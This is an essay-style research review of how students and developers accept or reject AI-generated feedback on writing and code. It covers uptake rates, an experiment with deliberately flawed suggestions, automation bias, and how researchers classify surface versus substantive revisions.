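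The study had 46 education undergraduates at a university in southern China. Each wrote an abstract of about 300 words for a Chinese research article that lacked one. A week later they received scores and comments from a teacher and from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, labelled "Assessment 1" and "Assessment 2", with the teacher first on half of the forms. They then had an hour to revise. The researchers compared the drafts to see whether each actionable comment had led to a change. Students rejected 40.1% of ChatGPT's comments and 19.8% of the teacher's. The paper also reports implementation rates of 39.6% for ChatGPT and 67.6% for the teacher, which presumably count the comments that students carried out in full, with the other accepted comments carried out in part.

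Distrust probably doesn't explain why students left sound feedback unused, because the forms did not show its source. Students might have guessed the source from the style, but Jacobsen and colleagues' participants were bad at guessing.

ChatGPT gave more general suggestions and more summary, while the teacher gave more specific solutions, explanations and praise. All nine students the researchers interviewed said they understood the teacher's comments better and agreed with them more. One found ChatGPT's comments long and hard to apply. Another was asked to add something she believed was already in her text, and suspected that the commenter hadn't read it properly.

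So the gap mostly reflects comments that were harder to use, and some that were probably wrong. The researchers may have made the comments worse by pasting in the article and the marking criteria only once, then having ChatGPT assess one abstract after another in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 could process only a limited amount of text at a time, so it may no longer have had access to the article when it assessed the later students' abstracts. A current model with access to the article might do much better.

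The researchers recorded whether students followed each comment but not whether it was correct, so how much of the 40.1% was under-use is unknown. Some rejections were also unavoidable. One student had to choose between her teacher's advice to shorten the background and ChatGPT's advice to expand it, and she followed ChatGPT.

A comment coded as rejected may still have helped the student. Of 261 revision cases, 19.2% involved changes that neither set of comments had asked for, and students often mentioned ChatGPT's feedback when discussing these changes. One student from the strongest group said its open-ended advice led her to return to her text and the criteria and come up with her own ideas.

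The interviews also give some evidence on whether students understand the feedback they get. The strongest writers liked ChatGPT's general suggestions, while the weakest needed someone to tell them what to change. *Stop perfecting the feedback* reports a similar split among three learners of English, where the strongest worked the AI feedback into the text efficiently and the weakest hardly used it. These groups are very small. Jansen and colleagues found that similar shares of children revised in all grades, though one might expect the youngest to revise least if understanding were the main obstacle. The shares could be similar because the feedback was simpler for younger children.

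*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) notes that students may reject comments on content when they believe the system has misread their meaning. AlphaGalileo's press release *New Study Reveals Why Students Reject ChatGPT Feedback in Academic Writing* says second-language students rejected 45.9% of ChatGPT's feedback, with rates of 58.7% for content and 41.3% for form. The higher rate for content would fit this explanation, but the last two figures add up to exactly 100%, so they may be shares of the rejected comments. In that case they would not show which kind of comment students reject more readily.

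### What research on advice predicts

Psychologists have studied how people take advice for decades, mostly with numerical estimates. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's figure and estimates again. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved divided by how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

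Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 140 and settles on 112 has moved 12/40 of the way to the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.3. People usually move less than halfway, even when the adviser is as well informed as they are. Psychologists call this advice discounting.

If writers discount advice, we would expect them to keep their own text whoever is commenting. This fits the finding that students rejected a fifth of the teacher's comments, and one student's remark that she tended to agree with feedback that addressed her own concerns. Discounting explains less well why some students changed nothing. Changing an estimate from 100 to 112 takes a second, but adding a paragraph on almond milk might take an evening, so a student can be fully convinced by a comment and still not act on it.

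Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, particularly after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than a person. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm. Aversion would predict the lower ratings that Nazaretsky and Mertens found. It might also explain why more of Karjus and colleagues' students found AI feedback unhelpful towards the end of the semester, when they had seen more of its mistakes, though they may just have been tired of the exercise. The students who trusted AI more than their teachers seem to show appreciation. Because the same kind of feedback can produce either reaction, neither theory will help much in predicting whether people act on feedback until researchers know what triggers each reaction.

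Jacobsen and colleagues tested a more specific idea, the expertise heuristic, which holds that people judge a message by how expert its author seems. They expected participants to prefer and follow feedback that they thought came from an expert. But participants rated messages they attributed to experts no higher than those they attributed to fellow students. Whether participants thought the author was human seemed to affect their ratings but not their uptake of the feedback.

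### What raises engagement

In the largest study of how to get students to use AI feedback, Alsaiari and colleagues compared three versions of their platform, each run in a different semester. The study covered 13,037 students and 51,296 pieces of study material. In the first version, students got a fixed list of comments. In the second, they got no comments but could click an icon to chat with a model. The third gave comments, invited students to choose which suggestions to work on, and opened a chat about their choices. Students could skip these steps.

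| | Fixed comments | Optional chat | Choose, then discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Semester 1, 2025 | Semester 2, 2025 | Semester 1, 2026 |
| Language model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
| What counted as uptake | Editing immediately after the comments | Asking the model for help, then editing | Any edit after the comments |
| Materials with uptake | 18.8% | 0.2% | 28.9% |
| Estimated uptake | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |

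The estimates in the last row allow for one student writing several pieces. Students with the optional chat received no critique unless they asked for help, so the rate for that chat isn't really an uptake rate for feedback. Still, they opened the chat for only 1% of drafts, which suggests that putting a chat button next to an essay may not be enough to get students to use it.

The gap between the first and third versions is harder to interpret. Students weren't randomly assigned, the third cohort had a newer model whose comments may have been better, and its definition of uptake was looser. A student in the first cohort who read the comments, assessed her own work and only then edited it would not have counted as using the feedback. The looser definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because students in the third cohort also averaged 0.87 edits per piece, against 0.46 in the first.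 The cohorts may also have differed in other ways, since classmates rated the work of the optional-chat cohort, who hardly ever used the model, slightly higher than that of the cohort with fixed comments.

Other ideas have less evidence behind them. Judging by the MIT Media Lab results, students might put in more effort if a teacher visibly reads their revisions than if they only receive the same comments. *Stop perfecting the feedback* proposes six phases in which students revise alone with AI feedback, discuss it with a partner and then with the whole class, and revise again, but it does not test the whole sequence.

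Even with the structured version, students on Alsaiari and colleagues' platform selected suggestions for 63% of the pieces of work but edited only 28.9%. So for at least a third of the pieces, a student chose advice to work on and then changed nothing.

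## Accepting feedback that is wrong

Following bad feedback can leave a student with a worse draft than she started with, for example if she builds her argument on a source that doesn't exist, whereas ignoring good feedback leaves her draft as it was. This over-trust is hard to detect in field data, because an edit that matches a wrong comment looks just like an edit that matches a good one. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately putting errors in the feedback.

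### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

Tao and colleagues did this in an upper-level data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching and explained how educational data could test their position. The drafts averaged about 360 words. GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each draft, two on each part of the proposal. One of each pair was sound, and the other had a particular kind of flaw.

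| Part of the proposal | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Accurate, relevant support for the hypothesis | *Fabrication*: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data source | Useful details to add about data collection | *Decontextualization*: an irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | A feasible improvement to the method | *Invalid inference*: a logically wrong reading of possible results |
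| Writing | A fix for a real problem of clarity, organisation or grammar | *Genre mismatch*: putting the hypothesis after a long background section |

Readers have to check for the flaws in different ways. A careful reader can spot an invalid inference from the suggestion alone, but she has to look up a theory or already know the field to tell that it is invented. She has to keep her own assignment in mind to see that a data source is irrelevant or a structure unsuitable.

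One of the researchers checked 152 of the suggestions, written for 19 students, and found that 147 were as intended. The other five were meant to be sound, but three overstated a theoretical claim, one proposed an unsuitable method, and one described a problem that wasn't in the draft. So a few rejections of supposedly sound advice were probably justified.

All students saw the eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the selection-only group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. In the justification group, 64 students did the same and wrote a brief reason for each decision. The 62 students in the batch group first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, which imitates chatbots that offer to apply a whole list of changes. Because of a configuration error,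 batch students who chose "some" could not pick more than one suggestion. The researchers therefore used only that group's first choice, and the main comparison is between the other two groups, which had 129 students in total.

### Having to give a reason

Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Those who had to give reasons accepted 41%.

| | Selection only | Justification |
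|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Difference | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, which could easily be chance. Acceptance of each of the four flawed suggestions fell by a statistically significant amount. Tao and colleagues also report that giving reasons cut the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73%. Odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, so the students' acceptance rate itself fell by less, a bit more than a third.

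Deciding on each suggestion separately made little difference. In the batch group, 32% of students accepted everything, compared with 31% in the selection-only group, who decided on one suggestion at a time. The researchers had expected individual decisions to make students more selective, and they conclude that having to give a reason is what helped. Fewer students accepted everything in the justification group, but the difference from the selection-only group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Students in the selection-only group who accepted everything took a median of 53 seconds, or under seven seconds per suggestion, while the others in that group took about two minutes.

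Writing reasons may have stopped some students from accepting the whole list, but it probably also helped those who were already choosing among suggestions to choose better. A rough calculation from the published rates, excluding students who accepted all eight suggestions, shows that the selection-only group accepted about 73% of sound suggestions and 49% of flawed ones, while the justification group accepted about 83% and 30%. These subgroups are no longer strictly comparable, because the researchers didn't randomly assign students to them, but the difference is still large.

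### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions, was 16 percentage points without reasons and 45 with them. This increase is better evidence than the drop in flawed acceptances alone, because a student can avoid bad advice by rejecting nearly everything. She would then accept fewer sound suggestions too, and her discrimination might not improve.

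The meaning of a difference in percentage points depends on where the two rates lie. Going from 80% to 96%, which leaves almost no errors, takes more skill than going from 50% to 66%. Signal detection theory offers a measure that accounts for this by separating how well a person can tell two kinds of things apart from how ready the person is to say yes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains this separation for decisions made with automated help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people taking a model's advice, counting the acceptance of correct advice as a "hit" and the acceptance of incorrect advice as a "false alarm".

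Suppose that each suggestion gives a student an impression of how good it is. Sound suggestions make a better impression on average, but some flawed ones look good too, so the two sets of impressions overlap. The student accepts anything that seems good enough. If both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, d-prime (written d′) is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

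d′ = z(acceptance rate for sound) − z(acceptance rate for flawed)

Here z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, a rate of 84% gives about 1, and rates below 50% give negative numbers. For the two groups:

- Selection only: z(0.81) − z(0.65) = 0.88 − 0.39 ≈ 0.5
- Justification: z(0.86) − z(0.41) = 1.08 − (−0.23) ≈ 1.3

A d′ of 0 would mean that students could not tell sound suggestions from flawed ones. Under the same assumptions, a student shown one of each side by side would pick the sound one about 64% of the time at a d′ of 0.5 and about 82% of the time at a d′ of 1.3.

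The average of the two z-values measures how readily students accepted suggestions, with 0 meaning no leaning either way. It was 0.63 in the selection-only group and 0.43 in the justification group, so both groups leaned towards accepting. Having to give reasons made students only slightly stricter, and most of the improvement came from telling correct suggestions from wrong ones more accurately.

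These d′ values are approximate because they come from pooled rates, and students differed a lot. Calculating d′ for each student would be difficult with only four suggestions of each kind. A student who accepts all four sound suggestions has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers often avoid this by adding half to the number accepted and one to the number offered, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), where people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones. Four out of four then becomes 4.5/5, or 90%. A student who accepts everything gets 90% for both kinds and a d′ of 0, while one who makes no mistakes gets 90% and 10%, for a d′ of about 2.6. No student could score higher than that, so a better test of individuals would need more suggestions.

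### The reasons students gave

Tao and colleagues also coded the 256 reasons the justification group gave for accepting or rejecting flawed suggestions. One researcher did most of the coding, so the counts mostly reflect one informed reader's interpretation.

Students who accepted a flawed suggestion mostly gave vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a rule of thumb. One wrote "extra evidence always nice" about the invented theory, and some assumed that any additional data source would make a study more credible. The rule is often true, but these students didn't ask whether it held for this theory or this data source. When the model suggested delaying the hypothesis, some students repeated its claims that the change would improve flow or readability, so people can apparently take their reason for accepting a persuasive comment from the comment itself.

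Many students who correctly rejected the feedback did so for the wrong reason. Only 14 of the 64 students rejected the invented theory because they doubted that it or its references were true. Some had checked the source, some knew enough about learning to find the claim odd, and some were merely suspicious. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it. One asked why she would cite evidence against her own side, and that reasoning would lead a student to reject a sound counterargument too.

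Students did better with the invalid inference, where 22 noticed the faulty logic. This fits the idea that errors are easier to catch when the evidence against them is in the suggestion itself. For the data source and the structure, a common reason for rejecting the suggestion was that the change was unnecessary. Some students explained this well, for instance by saying that a short proposal didn't need a national dataset. Others wrote only "Not really necessary", and some gave that same answer for every flawed suggestion. They may have thought carefully without writing down their reasoning, or they may have just wanted to finish quickly.

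Students who knew more about the subject seem to have caught more of the wrong feedback, so having to give reasons may mainly help those who need it least. Tao and colleagues raise this concern but couldn't test it, because the activity was anonymous and they didn't measure what students already knew.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally get from a current model. The researchers chose this proportion to see enough mistakes in one session, and they warn against treating 65% or 41% as estimates of what happens in ordinary use. The effect of those rates on a text also depends on how many of a critic's suggestions are flawed. The students might have been more trusting if fewer suggestions had been flawed, or more careful if the proposal had counted towards their grade.

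Students only had to tick a suggestion, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the draft. In ordinary revision, a student who accepted the invented theory would have to write a passage about it. She might discover while looking it up that it didn't exist, or give up because it was too much work. The experiment is therefore better evidence about tools that make changes at a click than about comments in the margin. Nobody graded the revised drafts, so we don't know whether the justification group ended up with better proposals.

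The researchers can't say why having to give reasons helped. The extra time spent writing may have been enough. Asking for a reason could also hint that some suggestions are bad. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because students didn't become more suspicious of sound suggestions. That rules out blanket suspicion, but a hint could also make students read more closely, which would help them spot flawed suggestions without making them doubt sound ones. If so, the effect might fade once students got used to being asked. The researchers suggest adding a group that does some other writing for the same length of time, which would separate the effect of time from that of giving reasons.

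All this evidence comes from one session in one course. The students were studying data science, so they may have been better than most at judging a method of analysis.

### Earlier tools for checking writing

Second-language writers had to deal with unreliable automated feedback well before chatbots. *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing* (Ranalli, 2021) followed six Mandarin-speaking university students who ran one of their own course papers through Grammarly. Ranalli recorded their screens and interviewed them about which corrections they accepted, changed or ignored. These six students' use of the feedback depended on how much they trusted the tool, although previous researchers had thought that students with better English made better use of such feedback. They mostly treated the feedback as proofreading and didn't try to learn from it, perhaps because it usually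 supplied the correction.

This study describes how people behave, but it has too few students to provide a rate. It also dates from a time when the tool mainly offered specific corrections, which are easier to check than comments on theory and evidence. More recent reports describe similar habits. Tao and colleagues cite a case study in which Chinese students described mechanically clicking "accept, accept" on ChatGPT's suggestions, and a survey of 156 Pakistani students in which 35% said they accepted AI suggestions without critical evaluation. Both rely on self-reports.

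Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, measured actual behaviour and used feedback with naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. American eighth-graders designed roller coasters in a simulation and wrote essays explaining the physics. A program called PyrEval checked each essay for six key ideas and showed the student a chart with a tick next to each idea it found and a question mark next to each one it did not. The chart also gave the program's confidence in each result, and students knew that it could be wrong. In a sample of 60 students, the researchers found 91 errors in 360 checks, or 25%.

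PyrEval reported 105 ideas as missing, but 24 of them were in the essay. Students revised the idea in 22 of those 24 cases (92%). They revised 76% of all 105 ideas, which means they acted on about 58 of the 81 correct reports (72%). On these numbers, students were more likely to follow the feedback when it was wrong.

They weren't necessarily gullible, since a student who has already explained that a higher drop gives more energy can easily explain it again, while a student who really did leave the idea out may not understand it well enough to add it. Following a mistaken report probably led to some repetition, which is less harmful than citing an invented theory. The sample leaves out students who never submitted a revision, so all the uptake figures are higher than they would be for a whole class.

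PyrEval's more common mistake was to mark a missing idea as present, which it did 67 times. Students revised the missing idea in only 15 of these cases. A critique can therefore mislead a reviser by leaving out a problem, even if every comment in it is correct.

### Automation bias

In other kinds of work, psychologists call this pattern automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency of users to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. The students who accepted the invented theory made an error of commission, and those who left a wrongly ticked idea alone made an error of omission.

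Researchers usually measure automation bias by how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains for computer-aided pathology. Tao and colleagues had no first judgments to compare, so some of their students may have had no view on the theory for the model to overturn.

Medical experiments show that expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most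 experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, in which 223 health professionals did worse with incorrect AI recommendations than with none.

A radiologist choosing a category has to give an answer, and the suggestion is one of the possible answers, whereas a writer revising a paragraph can leave it alone. Writers also spend hours with their own text and know what they meant by it, which should make wrong comments on meaning easier to reject. They are closer to the radiologist's position when a comment is about facts or theory they don't know.

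Over-trust is not universal either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with a computer. It misled them on 1.7% of opportunities, and they missed the chance to benefit from it on 3.9%. The paper also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance in systems that combine people and AI. So the 65% in the proposal experiment should not be treated as a general human tendency. People seem to make more mistakes when checking is hard, when the system appears to know more than they do, and when accepting is easy.

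### Wrong comments on code

Models that review code sometimes make things up or object to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code and to justify a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the verdict. A developer who judges comments by how persuasive they are may then accept wrong feedback.

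Developers do reject some wrong comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* examined 470 discussions of AI comments that developers had replied to but not marked as resolved. In 67 of them (14%), the developer rejected the suggestion as incorrect. Usually the model had misunderstood the code, and in four cases it invented something, such as set-up steps that never existed. However, a developer who believed a wrong comment and changed the code would probably have marked the thread as resolved, and the study would then have counted that comment as useful.

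No controlled experiment appears to have given developers deliberately wrong review comments on their own code and counted how many they followed. The closest is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition doesn't hold. The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, saw short Python functions with assertions that a model had written and judged whether each assertion correctly described what the function should do.

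Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions to be correct, but also 51% of the incorrect ones, which gives a discrimination of 23 points and a d′ of about 0.6. That is close to the figure for students who chose suggestions without giving reasons, though the tasks are too different for a firm comparison. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, at around 4 out of 5. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who did better.

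One function in the experiment returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The flawed assertion for it looks plausible but raises an error on some correct answers if the first list contains the same item twice. Only 10% of participants saw that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct version. Finding the flaw requires thinking of a list with a repeated item. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, against 97 seconds for those who accepted one. In a follow-up where ten developers talked through their decisions, 7 of the 12 judgments that drew on intuition were wrong.

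Participants judged assertions about someone else's code and did not have to change anything. A developer reading a comment on her own pull request knows the code better and can run it, so she may catch more, but she may also be in a hurry to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), a questionnaire study of reviewing AI-written code, calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers, especially junior and mid-level ones.

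### What else might help

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but they don't seem to be enough. In the proposal experiment, students who only had to choose among suggestions accepted most of the flawed ones, despite a note after the list warning them about AI mistakes. The eighth-graders had both a warning and a confidence score. Neither study included a group without the warning, so the warnings may still have helped a little. Making people think less of AI feedback might not protect them either. In the preprint *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, students rated identical feedback lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, but they made more revisions than students who thought it came from a teacher.

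Explanations help only sometimes. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, adding plain-language descriptions to assertions didn't improve participants' accuracy. Participants were less accurate when a description left out part of what the assertion checked than when it was exact. They were also more confident with the incomplete description than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than working it out alone. An explanation might therefore expose an invalid inference, but it wouldn't expose an invented theory, because the model can explain that theory well.

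Sources may work better than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. But sources help only if they are real and someone opens them. In the proposal experiment, the invented theory came with references, and one student found it reassuring to have existing studies to cite.

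Asking for reasons is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt a quick decision to make people think. Others ask people to decide before they see the model's advice, or delay the advice, or show it only on request. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, lists similar ideas from other researchers, including arguments for alternative answers and estimates of uncertainty. *Beyond AI advice* proposes combining independent judgments by the person and the model, without ever showing the person the model's advice. This is hard to apply to revision because there is no obvious way to average two opinions about a paragraph. A writer could, however, list the changes she intends to make before she opens the comments. She would then be less likely to abandon her own priorities because of a confidently worded comment, but the idea seems untested with AI feedback on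 writing.

Some teachers already ask students for reasons. Tao and colleagues mention Australian instructors who require a log with 50 to 75 words on each decision to use or reject AI output. They also cite a Saudi course in which students kept similar logs and improved their writing fluency, but the course included other teaching on how to work with AI, so it's unclear how much the logs helped. Writing 50 words on each of ten comments would be a lot of work for a student, and might produce more of the empty answers that already appeared in the experiment. The researchers suggest more specific questions, such as what evidence the student would need before accepting a suggestion. They haven't tested this, and it isn't known whether the benefit of giving reasons lasts beyond one session or holds when only one suggestion in twenty is wrong.

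A tool can also remove bad comments before anybody reads them. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a system, tested on Atlassian's software projects, that checks whether a model's review comment fits the code it refers to. The system scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of bad comments it catches, at an average cost of about $0.009. Its assessments matched developers' preferences 67% of the time, though those preferences are a doubtful standard if developers sometimes prefer comments that are wrong. Such a filter could also miss a comment that describes the code accurately but recommends the wrong fix.

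## Surface and substantive revision

Even if a filter removed every wrong comment, a student could act on all the remaining ones and hand in nearly the same essay. Her uptake rate would be 100%, but researchers would need to know what kind of changes she made to interpret it.

A surface revision changes spelling, grammar, wording or formatting and leaves the meaning as it was. A substantive revision changes the content, the argument, the structure or, in code, what the program does. Writing researchers mostly work from a taxonomy that Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published in 1981. Guislain (1988), in *Revision*, reviews the early research on how writers revise and sets out their categories. Surface changes, in Faigley and Witte's definition, "do not bring new information to a text or remove old information". Changes that do add or remove content are "text-base" changes. Each half then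 divides in two:

| Category | Rule | Example from the oat milk essay |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: formal | Spelling, tense, number, modality, abbreviation, punctuation, format | "prices rises" becomes "prices rise" |
| Surface: meaning-preserving | Paraphrase | "costs more" becomes "is more expensive" |
| Text-base: microstructure | Content changes, but a summary of the text would not | The student adds the price of a carton in her local shop |
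| Text-base: macrostructure | A summary of the text would change | The student adds that the two milks are substitutes, so a price floor for one raises demand for the other |

A writer can use any of the same six operations, such as adding, deleting or reordering, in each of the last three categories, so knowing that a student added something doesn't tell us how deep the revision was.

### Hard cases

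Suppose the student had written that the price floor would "reduce" demand for oat milk, and she changes the word to "increase". This is a macrostructure change because any summary of her essay would now be different, but measures based on size would miss it because she replaced only one word. *Proofreading student writing*, a tool for people who check students' work, ranks interventions from a light to a heavy touch and sorts additions and deletions by length: five words or fewer, six to nine, and ten or more. These bands help a proofreader see how much of the text is still the student's own, but inserting "not", which can reverse a claim, falls in the smallest one.

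The taxonomy handles hedges poorly. It lists modality (words such as "may" and "must") among the formal changes, next to spelling. But if the medical researcher changes "prevents relapse" to "may prevent relapse", she has altered the main claim of the abstract. The summary rule gives a more sensible answer here, though that answer depends on how detailed the summary is.

Reordering can be a surface or a substantive revision. Yu and Xie (2025), in *Generative AI vs. Teachers*, print two versions of a Chinese high-school student's paragraph about after-school tutoring. Both give the same three benefits, but the second version moves the first benefit to the end. The move neither adds nor removes information, so it looks like a surface change by Faigley and Witte's definition. Yu and Xie nevertheless think the logic improved, and they treat this kind of reordering as a response to feedback on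 meaning. In a story, moving one sentence can put an effect before its cause.

In code, a revision is substantive if it changes how the program behaves. Suppose a function adds up prices in a variable called `total`, and a loop inside the function uses `total` again for something else, so the function returns the wrong sum. Renaming the inner variable fixes the bug, so it is a substantive revision even though only a name changed. Most renaming doesn't affect behavior and is a surface revision. Changing `timeout` to `timeout_seconds` is one example, but it may stop the next developer from entering milliseconds, and it could be the most valuable change in the pull request.

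People have also classified changes to programs for decades. In *An Empirical Study of Program Modification Histories*, Zelinka (1983) built a taxonomy from the records that large projects keep of every change, and discussed using it in a tool for updating user documentation. For that purpose, what matters is presumably whether a user would notice the change, which is a different distinction from surface versus substantive.

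### How researchers code revisions

The first step is to line up the two drafts. In the tutoring paragraph, pairing sentences by their order shows three rewritten sentences. Matching them by content instead shows one sentence moved to the end, "have not understand" corrected to "have not understood", and some new linking words. The researcher's choice of method therefore affects how many revisions are counted and how deep they seem. *Measuring the evolution of a revised document* (2014) borrows a method that molecular biologists use to align DNA or protein sequences, because ordinary document comparison tools are slow to use on large numbers of texts.

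Revisions are easier to analyze when everyone starts from the same draft. *Understanding Students' Revisions in Writing* (2015) draws on a study in which students improved a short essay provided by the researchers, some with automated feedback and some without. But students in such a study are working on an essay they didn't write and may not care about.

Next, a coder labels each change. A single edit often does two things, for example when a student rewrites a sentence to fix its verb and also adds a new reason. The coding rules must specify whether that counts as one revision or two and, if one, which label it gets.

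Two people then label the same changes independently so that the researchers can check how often they agree. Yu and Xie's coders agreed on 89.3% of revision operations at first and on 96.4% after discussing their disagreements with the teachers. The first figure is a better measure of how clear the categories are, because the second includes cases the coders settled by discussion. Raw percentages can also make a coding scheme look more reliable than it is. If 90% of changes are surface changes, two coders who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

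Language models can do the labelling faster, as they did for Sun and colleagues' code comments. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, Zafar and Yousaf (2026) give some idea of where the models go wrong with writing. They recorded 43 undergraduates learning English as they wrote an essay in 20 minutes. A Gemini model then described how each student had revised, using the final essay, snapshots taken every three minutes and a log of deletions. Of the 43 students, 41 rated the model 4 or 5 out of 5 for spotting where they revised or hesitated, but only 32 rated it that highly for matching their actual thinking.

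Five students said that the model had treated small changes, such as fixing typos and rephrasing, as substantive revision. They said this in answers to open questions, so others may have noticed it without mentioning it. Backspaces look much the same whether the writer mistyped a word or changed her mind. A labeller with two finished drafts can compare what the sentences mean, but the students' reports are still a reason to check a model's labels against human ones before relying on them.

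### What students changed before chatbots

Students made mostly surface revisions long before software commented on their work. In a 1980 experiment that Guislain describes, Lillian Bridwell gave 100 twelfth-graders one class period to write an essay and another to revise it, and 57% of their revisions were at the surface or word level. Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. When the experts revised those students' essays, they made more changes to the overall meaning.

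Later researchers report the same tendency. Kashefi (2022) cites work in which inexperienced writers typically changed the wording but not the organisation or main ideas. Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997), in *La révision de texte*, gave 35 secondary students and eight teachers of French the same four stories, with problems at three levels based on Faigley and Witte's model. The two groups' revisions differed in more than the number of corrections.

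Students may mostly correct errors because that is what they have learnt to do. In a 1979 survey of 248 American college freshmen, 70% said their teachers had seldom or never required revision beyond correcting errors. These are students' recollections, but they fit the experiments.

Automated writing evaluation software such as Criterion, Grammarly and the Chinese program Pigai mostly commented on language. *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue* (Hyland, 2025) describes a study in which Hyland and Victor Zhang followed two Chinese students for 16 weeks. The teacher's feedback covered 16 types of error, and Pigai's covered eight. The paper also cites research in which second-language students using such software made fewer errors from one draft of an essay to the next.

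Yu and Xie list uptake rates of 11.5%, 49% and 73% for the older programs, and attribute the lowest mainly to inaccurate feedback. When nearly all the comments are about language, though, even a 73% rate is evidence only that students corrected a lot of language.

### After feedback from language models

Language models comment on ideas and structure as well as surface errors, so studies can show how students respond to both kinds of feedback. Yu and Xie's study has the clearest counts. Sixty students aged 16 and 17, with lower-intermediate English, each wrote two essays of 150 to 200 words. Half received their class teacher's feedback on the first essay and ChatGPT's on the second, and the other half received the reverse. The researchers asked both sources for comments on the surface (spelling, grammar, word use) and on meaning (ideas, organisation, logic).

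| | ChatGPT | Class teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Surface comments | 745 | 856 |
| Acted on | 642 (86%) | 786 (92%) |
| Comments on meaning | 306 | 241 |
| Acted on | 98 (32%) | 70 (29%) |

Whether students acted on a comment depended heavily on its type and little on whether it came from the teacher or the AI. The exact rates are doubtful, however, because each student should have received the teacher's comments on only one of the two essays, yet the table includes 1,097 teacher comments, the number he wrote on all 120 first drafts. Unless students saw more feedback than the design implies, they never received some of the comments counted as ignored.

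This could exaggerate the gap. Two markers will often flag the same misspelling, so a student who corrected it after reading one set of comments would appear to have followed both. Their advice about ideas would overlap less often. At the extreme, if half of the comments on meaning went unseen and were all counted as ignored, the true rate for meaning would be around 60%, still well below the rate for surface comments. In the paper's separate count of how students responded to each comment, they did nothing about 61% of ChatGPT's comments on meaning and 62% of the teacher's. That implies a rate nearer 40% than 30%, and Yu and Xie don't explain the difference.

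The two types of comment also differed in how much work they left to the student. For surface errors, ChatGPT was told to supply a correct form that students could copy, but for meaning it was told only to make suggestions. Developers, too, act more often on comments that include code to paste in. The difference in work may therefore explain some of the gap, but we can't tell how much without comments on meaning that include a ready-made paragraph, which would defeat much of the purpose of setting an essay.

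Other recent figures are less informative about the depth of revision. The rates from Jansen et al. and Alsaiari et al. count any edit, however small. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 70 graduate students to feedback from a teacher or from a model with one of two kinds of prompt. The title gives the main result, but the revisions students skipped may have been deep or trivial.

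### Two causes of shallow revision

A student's revisions may be shallow because the critique raised only shallow points, or because it also raised deeper points that she didn't address. A better critic would help in the first case. In the second, the critic might already be excellent, and judging it by her revisions would penalize it for her choices.

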